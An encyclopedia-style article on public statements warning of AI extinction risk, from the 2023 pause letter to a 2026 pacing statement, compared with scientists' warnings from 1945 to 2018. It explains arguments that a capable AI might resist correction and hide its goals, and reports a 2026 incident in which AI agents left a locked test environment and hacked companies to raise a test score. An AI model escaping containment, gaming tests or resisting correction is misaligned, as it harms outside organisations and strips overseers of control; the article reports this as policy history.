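# Open letters and expert statements warning of extinction risk from AI

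## What these statements are and who organises them

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company heads and other public figures have signed short public statements warning that advanced AI could end humanity or escape human control. Two American non-profit organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, published the first three of the four main statements. Employees of leading AI companies signed the fourth.

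| Statement | Date | Organiser | Claim | Request | Signers at launch | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI labs are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, imposed by governments if labs do not act | Hundreds | 31,810 (mid-2026) |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | AI carries a risk of human extinction | Make reducing that risk a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds | No running total |
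| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Companies are rushing to build AI that outperforms all humans (in the preamble) | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 800 | 134,015 (mid-2026) |
| Pacing statement | 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies, with non-profit support | Automated AI research may push progress beyond human understanding or control | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing development | 1,134 | 1,324 (2 August 2026) |

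The signature counts measure different things. Anyone can sign the two Future of Life Institute texts online, so their totals mostly reflect how far each campaign reached. The pause letter began with hundreds of names, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by the AI pioneer Bengio. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), now lists 31,810. The superintelligence statement launched with over 800, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Its website, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, at one point showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute later listed 134,015.

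The pacing statement drew its signers from a much smaller pool, the staff of a handful of companies. Stan (2026) reported the first day's count in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Willison (2026) reported a higher count five days later. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists signers by name without a total.

### The basic concepts

Extinction risk means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Many writers prefer the broader term existential risk, which also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The four texts differ in how directly they raise the subject. The extinction statement is only about extinction risk. The pause letter contains the phrase "loss of control of our civilization", and the preamble to the superintelligence statement puts extinction at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence. The pacing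 statement does not contain the word "extinction".

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though the Future of Life Institute has not defined it quite consistently. The preamble uses "essentially all", but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release in a version dated March 2026, uses "most". The difference matters for a ban because a system could outperform humans at most cognitive tasks well before it did so at essentially all of them.

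A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. GPT-4, which the pause letter used as its benchmark, was OpenAI's newest model in March 2023.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to improve AI. When each generation speeds up the development of the next, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". Of the four statements, only the pacing statement relies on this idea. Its signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

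AI might escape human control because developers cannot reliably tell what a system will pursue in situations unlike its training. They do not write a modern system's goals line by line, but train it on data and reward it for good results. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that if such a system also planned better than people do, it could hide the conflict until nobody was able to stop it. Automated AI research would leave less time to notice. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees about self-preservation, because he thinks machines will have no wish to survive unless somebody programs it into them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies in order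 to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This incident is only partly relevant to the argument, since agents that break containment for a test score are still far from being a system that people cannot stop.

### The two main organisers

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the postdoctoral scholar Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. It has also worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but now works mostly on AI. It makes research grants, runs conferences and lobbies governments in the United States and Europe.

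In 2015 Elon Musk funded the Future of Life Institute's first large project, giving $10 million for research on AI safety. The institute distributed about $7 million of it to 37 projects in the first round. Its *Finances* page describes this as seed funding for the world's first academic grant programme in the field. On the same page, the institute rules out donations from Big Tech.

A much larger gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He donated Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose price had shot up. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups, values the donation at $665.8 million and reports that most of it became an endowment. It puts the institute's 2023 income at only $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. Buterin's donation covered the rest of that year's costs.

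Buterin expected the institute to sell only $10–25 million worth of the tokens, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, but it raised around $500 million from them. In March 2026 he said that he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, which in his view had moved from a wide agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy around AI. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) adds that he warned against centralised AI safety policies and large-scale lobbying. Although Buterin is the institute's largest donor, his gift was unconditional, so he cannot control how the institute spends it. The endowment also means that the institute does not need money from AI companies.

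Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022 with Oliver Zhang, and now directs it. Its stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an important early funder. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks argued from precedent, saying that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries have cooperated to lower the risk of nuclear war.

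In 2023 the Center asked for no particular policy, but by 2026 it had become more specific. The public can sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements" on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the website of a campaign fronted by online video creators. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

Two other organisations, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the pacing statement, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The people and organisations behind the statements do overlap, though. Encode, then called Encode Justice, wrote a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, and Krakovna signed the pacing statement as a Google researcher.

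### How a joint statement might work

Signatures on an open letter or statement can provide evidence of what experts believe, make those beliefs common knowledge so that it is safer for others to speak, or add pressure for a specific action. A statement can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

A warning signed by the people building a technology may be evidence even for readers who cannot judge the technical arguments, especially if the warning could cost the signers' employers money. How strong that evidence is depends on who did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a rough calculation by Andrew Trask for the pacing statement. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Trask estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% overall.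 The other 96% may disagree, be afraid to sign, or never have seen the text. An anonymous survey of the whole workforce could help show which, and whether the signers' views are typical or those of a worried minority.

The wording of a statement also limits what its signatures show. Mowshowitz thinks the pacing statement went about as far as it could without losing signers, so a signature shows that the person believes at least what it says. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, objected that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to a reader and the end of humanity to a signer. With that ambiguity, nobody can tell from a signature which belief the signer holds. Still, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published revised probabilities for how AI development might go and attributed the change largely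 to the statement, along with other evidence from the previous two months.

A statement can also work by creating common knowledge, even if no expert changes their mind. Something is common knowledge when people know it, know that others know it, and know that others know that they know it. Suppose sixty researchers are privately worried, but each would say so only if fifty others did too. Nobody goes first, and each may mistake the others' silence for disagreement. An organiser can solve this problem by gathering the names in private and publishing them together.

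The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to the extinction statement that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared this concern. The Future of Life Institute used almost the same words two years later about opponents of a rush to superintelligence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The launch post *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed a related hope of bringing the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without being dismissed.

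Evidence for this mechanism would be people who had kept quiet, spoke up after the list was published, and named it as part of the reason. On the day the pacing statement launched, a GitHub user copied the list and counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter therefore agreed with the text but withheld their names. If the list made speaking safer, some of them should be willing to sign the next one openly, which offers a second test.

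An open letter can exert pressure only if it specifies who should act, what they should do, and how others can tell whether they did it. The pause letter met these conditions by calling on AI labs to publicly and verifiably halt the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. The phrase "global priority" in the extinction statement is so loose that almost any policy could satisfy it. Good evidence of pressure would be a company or government changing its plans to do what the signers requested, and citing them.

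In August 2026, a week after the pacing statement's release, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it by name in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But he first pointed to the incidents in which AI models had escaped and hacked real organisations, and those incidents are a rival explanation for much of what politicians and companies did that summer. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own model training because of the breach. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also opened with reports of AI agents hacking companies. When a statement and a later policy both follow the same alarming event, a resemblance between them is weak evidence that the statement influenced the policy.

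### Claim, demand and signers

Every such statement has a claim about the world, a demand for action and a list of signers, and readers can judge each separately. In the superintelligence statement, the text above the signatures contains only the demand, while the preamble contains the claims about what companies are building and what might go wrong. Readers can also easily read more into a signature than it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) includes a notice that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

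Someone can accept a statement's claim about AI risk without supporting the action it demands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and then signed the extinction statement, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, signed the pause letter while doubting that a six-month pause was the best idea. A person who thinks disaster unlikely could also support some demands as a precaution. For example, the pacing statement's signers want the ability to slow down but are not calling for a stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

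How much a signer's name counts as evidence depends on the question. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Of these, only Hinton's name is much help in judging whether superintelligence could be controlled. The others are better evidence that a ban might find support well outside the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* stressed this breadth, calling the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. A company head who signs may hope for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the regulated firms, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. That would be a reason to give the signature less weight and to examine the demand closely, but not to think the danger is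 any smaller.

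## Scientists' public warnings from 1945 to 2018

Long before AI, scientists signed joint warnings about what they or their colleagues had made. Their requests ranged from postponing a few laboratory experiments to abolishing war, and governments ignored or only partly met most of them. The main exception is a 1974 letter about genetic engineering, whose signers asked for a moratorium (a halt for a set time or until conditions are met) and got one. People who want to slow down AI often cite the letter because it succeeded.

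### The atomic scientists in 1945

In June 1945, eight weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret American atomic bomb programme, sent the government a report about how to reveal the weapon. The physicist James Franck chaired the group. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not protect its lead for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. The scientists expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb unless countries agreed on international control backed by real inspections.

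The group advised against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement was achievable. If it was, bombing without warning would destroy the trust that the agreement needed, so the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If it wasn't, the arms race would start as soon as anyone saw the bomb work, so the country would do better to keep it hidden and build up its lead. The group left room for using the bomb later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

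Franck took the report to Washington but never got to make this request in person, because an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Stimson may never have seen the report. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, had attached a note complaining that the group ignored the lives a quick end to the war would save. On 16 June a scientific panel of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence told the government that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

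The group's forecast was good. It had guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But a demonstration might not have prevented the race, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb in 1945, with help from spies inside the American programme.

One of the seven, the physicist Leo Szilard, then drafted a petition to President Truman. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the bomb's makers would have less excuse for silence. Fifty-nine people signed his first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, which he softened to attract more signatures. In the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues accepted that atomic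 attacks might be an effective way to fight. They asked Truman not to order any unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

Truman never saw the petition either. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, insisted that it go through official channels. He did not pass it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. The army also stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, a second site, after 67 people there had signed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle in it.

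Signing probably hurt some signers' careers. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, thinks it reasonable to conclude from the documents that the lists were for retaliation. The museum also reports that few signers went on working in the weapons industry. Some could not get security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work.

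These two texts are weak evidence of what public pressure can do, because neither was public. Most people in the bomb programme did not know what they were building, so Szilard could not create common knowledge among his colleagues, let alone among voters. Members of Franck's group recognised this problem and in September 1945 helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine for warning the public. In May 1946 it printed a censored version of their report.

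### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the Pugwash conferences

By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, which were far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a warning, and Albert Einstein signed it a week before he died. Ten of its eleven signers had won or would later win a Nobel Prize.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is the early text closest to the AI extinction statement, because its central claim was also about the end of humanity. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signers feared that radioactive dust would spread much further than the blast and kill most people slowly. They added that no expert considered extinction certain, but that nobody could rule it out. They also wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", but gave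 no evidence for this beyond their own enquiries.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle all disputes peacefully. It argued that a ban on nuclear weapons would be welcome but not enough, because both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out. Two of the eleven signatories added qualifications in footnotes. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie limited the renunciation of war to war between states, and the geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any disarmament be balanced.

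Russell had feared that the launch would be a "damp squib", but the world's press took a keen interest, as Pugwash's *Manifesto Press Conference, 9 July 1955* recounts. Governments did not renounce war, but the signers' other request, that scientists meet, led to a first meeting in 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it, and it took place in Pugwash, a Canadian village where he had a lodge. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the two-year delay to organisational and political difficulties.

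The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, some of whom advised their own governments. They could discuss ideas informally, without committing anyone, and take them home. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), Karnofsky, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found a fairly strong case that this influenced policy. People involved in the negotiations had credited the conferences for two treaties, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 limits on missile defences. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev also said that Pugwash scientists had been crucial to his views on nuclear weapons. Karnofsky cautioned that he was relying on a literature review and had not examined a detailed case. The historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more guarded, and think Pugwash shaped the climate of opinion and perhaps policy directly.

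If these accounts are right, years of private meetings deserve most of the credit, and the manifesto mattered because it started them. The meetings' American organisers budgeted for about $50,000 in 1963, but in most years they had to manage on roughly half that. Their contacts with Soviet scientists also exposed them to suspicion, and critics called Pugwash a Communist front, according to a review for ISSF, a forum on international security studies.

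### Pauling's petition and the test ban treaty

Linus Pauling, a chemist who had signed the manifesto, focused on the much narrower issue of nuclear testing. In May 1957 he gave a speech against it in St. Louis, and the audience was so enthusiastic that he wrote a petition the same evening, according to Abrams's *Linus Pauling* (2000). The petition, *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World*, claimed that every test spread radioactive material over the whole planet, damaging people's health and causing more children to be born with serious defects. Pauling and his co-signers asked for an international agreement to stop testing immediately. They thought it feasible because only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons.

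About 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's petition within two weeks. An archive record at Oregon State University shows that Pauling submitted it to the United Nations in January 1958 on behalf of himself and 9,234 others, and the number of signatories later passed 11,000, from 49 countries. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who "seem to be out of their own field of competence", according to the US National Library of Medicine.

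In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. When Gunnar Jahn, chair of the Norwegian Nobel Committee, presented Pauling with the Peace Prize, he asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about without Pauling. But Jahn was defending a controversial choice, which *Life* magazine called "a strange insult from Norway". The Nobel Prize website's *Linus Pauling* acknowledges that the treaty made it easier to give him the prize.

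Jerome Wiesner is a better witness because, as President Kennedy's science adviser, he had little reason to play down the government's own part. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) describes how he credited Pauling and two protest groups, Women Strike for Peace and the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), with persuading Kennedy.

In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, the historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit for the treaty to Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE who carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. By early 1963 the two governments were stuck on how many inspections a year to allow. Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev that April and persuaded him that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. He then proposed the conciliatory speech that Kennedy used to restart the talks.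 Wittner thinks Cousins had this influence partly because he led a mass movement, so public protest still matters in his account, but his article doesn't mention Linus Pauling.

The treaty can also be explained without the protests. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, Khrushchev was ready to accept a ban once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. The terms fit this explanation well, since the treaty did not ban underground tests and both superpowers carried out hundreds more. In his dissertation *Containing science*, Paul Rubinson found that the government consistently defeated American scientists' campaigns for disarmament throughout the Cold War by questioning the scientists' loyalty, promoting scientists who disagreed with them and sometimes adopting their arguments for its own ends.

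Pauling probably deserves some credit for making fallout a public issue, as do several other people and the scare over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He seems less likely to have changed what governments wanted from their weapons programmes. He had asked for an end to all testing, but the treaty ended only the tests that left radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, which worried parents were sending to laboratories. Few later warnings have concerned a harm that the public could measure so directly.

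During the campaign years, the three powers voluntarily stopped testing in autumn 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in August 1961, and the United States soon followed. Robinson writes that over the next 16 months the two carried out more tests than in the previous 16 years.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 researchers at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

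Berg and ten colleagues published their letter in *Science* and other journals in July 1974. The signers included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the new technique. The signers claimed only that some of the new molecules might prove dangerous and that nobody yet had the evidence to tell.

They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international conference for early 1975.

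The letter's readers could grant its main request themselves, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should come next. They did not agree at first. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the halt without new rules. Lawyers helped focus the discussion by explaining in one session that laboratories could face lawsuits if anyone fell ill.

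The participants ended the general halt and replaced it with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed a specially equipped laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, which were binding on the institutions it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

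Historians are less impressed by Asilomar than scientists tend to be. Susan Wright, who wrote a history of genetic engineering policy, criticised the organisers for leaving biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. This left laboratory safety, a subject on which biologists could present themselves as the only experts. In 2015, when scientists proposed a similar process for gene editing, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha objected that it would again let researchers decide which risks counted, before the public had any say.

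Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists also stood to benefit from regulating themselves, since credible rules of their own made it easier to argue against a law. Congress considered several bills on the research in 1977 and passed none.

The narrow agenda is defensible, since 140 people could settle laboratory safety in four days, but not the future of human genetics.

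In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review them. The residents spent months on the evidence and let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This suggests that inviting the public earlier might have delayed the biologists' research but probably would not have stopped it.

### The World Scientists' Warnings

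In 1992 about 1,700 scientists, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The warning said that people were damaging the living world in ways that might become irreversible. It called for less pollution and deforestation, a stable population, less poverty and equality for women. It acknowledged that forecasts of global warming were still uncertain, but said that uncertainty "cannot excuse complacency or delay in facing the threat".

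No particular person or institution could grant these requests. In 2017 the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues reviewed what had happened since the 1992 warning and published a second one, with 15,364 signers from 184 countries. Of the problems they tracked, only the thinning of the ozone layer had clearly improved, and governments had signed the treaty responsible for that in 1987, five years before the first warning. It is hard to identify anything the 1992 warning changed, though things might have gone even worse without it.

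### The first AI letters

The Future of Life Institute circulated its first open letter at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. More than 150 people signed at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, and thousands more signed later. They said that AI could bring huge benefits but also had pitfalls, and they asked for research on keeping it reliable and under human control. An attached document listed the possible loss of control over superintelligence among its research priorities.

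Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, wanted a text that could unite people who feared superintelligence with people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was damaging the field's reputation. The letter could do this by asking for research, which hardly anyone in the field opposed. Funders could also act on the request, and within days Musk gave the money for the grant programme described earlier. The letter was not the only reason for his donation, since he was already an adviser to the institute and both the letter and the donation came out of the same conference.

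In July 2015 the institute published a second letter, which called for a ban on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and other public figures had signed it by the launch. They argued that such weapons were feasible within years, and that an arms race was almost inevitable once one major power pushed ahead. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons need no rare materials, so the signers expected them to become cheap and to reach terrorists and dictators. The letter called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued against a ban, because a machine that feels no fear or anger might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

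Only governments could grant this request, and they were already discussing such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, when the letter came out. The signers added pressure to that process, which moved slowly. In November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Most wanted to, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

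The convention works by consensus, which gives every member a veto. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year. Russian objections blocked that plan after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American opposition. The delegates agreed only to start drafting, again by consensus, an instrument that may not be legally binding. The law professor Andreas Ziegler described the result as "minimal consensus" in the title of *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). By then armies were already using drones that can home in on a target without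 an operator, for example in Ukraine.

Researchers and engineers also tried refusing to work on military AI. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The decision was Google's alone, and in June it announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons. A month later DeepMind's founders and thousands of others signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon found other contractors for Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles.

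In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met. Participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, signed the principles. They agreed that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and that AI systems able to improve themselves recursively need "strict safety and control measures".

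California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. But they did not call for a halt, no funder could enforce them, and they did not define "strict". A company that signed in 2017 could therefore automate its AI research in 2026 without clearly violating them.

### Which AI statements resemble the 1974 letter

Berg's letter stood out because its signers and readers did the work themselves, in a small number of laboratories, and could stop. The number of signatures doesn't explain the biologists' success. The letter had eleven, as many as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, while the second environmental warning had over a thousand times as many. The four main AI statements differ widely in how far their signers and readers do the work themselves and could stop.

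| Text | Did the signers do the work? | Could they stop it themselves? | What would halt | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter (1974) | Yes | Largely, with their colleagues | Two kinds of experiment | After a conference planned for early 1975 |
| Pause letter | A few did | No | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Extinction statement | Many did, including company heads | Company heads could slow their own firms | Nothing specified | Not applicable |
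| Superintelligence statement | Mostly not | No | Development of superintelligence | With scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Pacing statement | Yes | No, they were roughly 4% of staff by one estimate | Nothing yet | Not applicable |

The extinction statement comes closest to the earlier moratoria in its signers' power over the work, since some of them ran the companies building the technology, but they did not ask themselves to stop anything. The pause letter is closest in form because it names a specific activity to pause and a minimum period. Its organisers appealed to the earlier moratoria as precedents, but they were mostly asking other people to stop.

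Biologists who complied in 1974 also gave up little, since they lost some months on certain experiments and could continue the rest of their research. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. An AI company that stops training new models risks losing customers, investors and staff to a rival that continues. The biologists would also have found it difficult to cheat, because they worked in order to publish, and a paper would have revealed the forbidden experiment. An AI company can train a model in secret and gain from it without publishing anything.

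The biologists depended on public money as well, so the NIH could enforce the rules once the voluntary phase was over. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions need to work out rules with the public early, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. By that standard, it was too late for frontier AI well before 2023, because corporate scientists already dominated the field.

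The pacing statement has more in common with the Franck Report. In both cases, people inside a secretive and competitive programme warned their own government about a race and asked it to seek international controls that others could check. Unlike the Franck Report's signers, the AI employees were able to publish their warning. Their request also has a precedent in nuclear testing. Rival governments eventually banned the tests they could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. Nobody can yet check the training of AI models from a distance, and the pacing statement's signers want governments to help build tools for doing so.

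## The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on tests such as the American bar exam, and other companies were hurrying to release competing models. The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March, and the press reported on it a week later.

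According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signers did not help draft it and first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

### The text

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. A footnote cites twelve books and papers in support, some about superintelligence and others about everyday harms. The letter then cites the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for managing advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance. It argues that AI labs are instead in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably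 control.

The drafters then asked four rhetorical questions. The first two were whether society should let machines fill the media with propaganda and whether it should automate every job, including fulfilling ones. The others were whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The drafters gave no argument that any of these things could happen. They concluded that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. This objection is about democracy as much as safety, since someone who expected AI to be perfectly safe could still object to a few companies deciding alone whether to automate everyone's job.

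The letter comes closest to mentioning extinction in the phrase "replace us". The Future of Life Institute's follow-up policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), was more direct. Published two weeks later, it warns that AI systems might come to place negligible value on human rights, human safety or even "human existence". A footnote cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, in which nearly half put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The institute has not explained why it left this out of the letter. One effect was that people who worried mainly about propaganda or jobs could sign alongside people who feared human extinction.

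The Future of Life Institute's letter cited a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now." It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling existing products and training smaller models during the pause.

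During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and probably no developer could have met it even for GPT-4. The letter claims "ample legal precedent" in a footnote but quotes only the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which require that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much lower standard, since a product can be reasonably safe while experts still have doubts about it.

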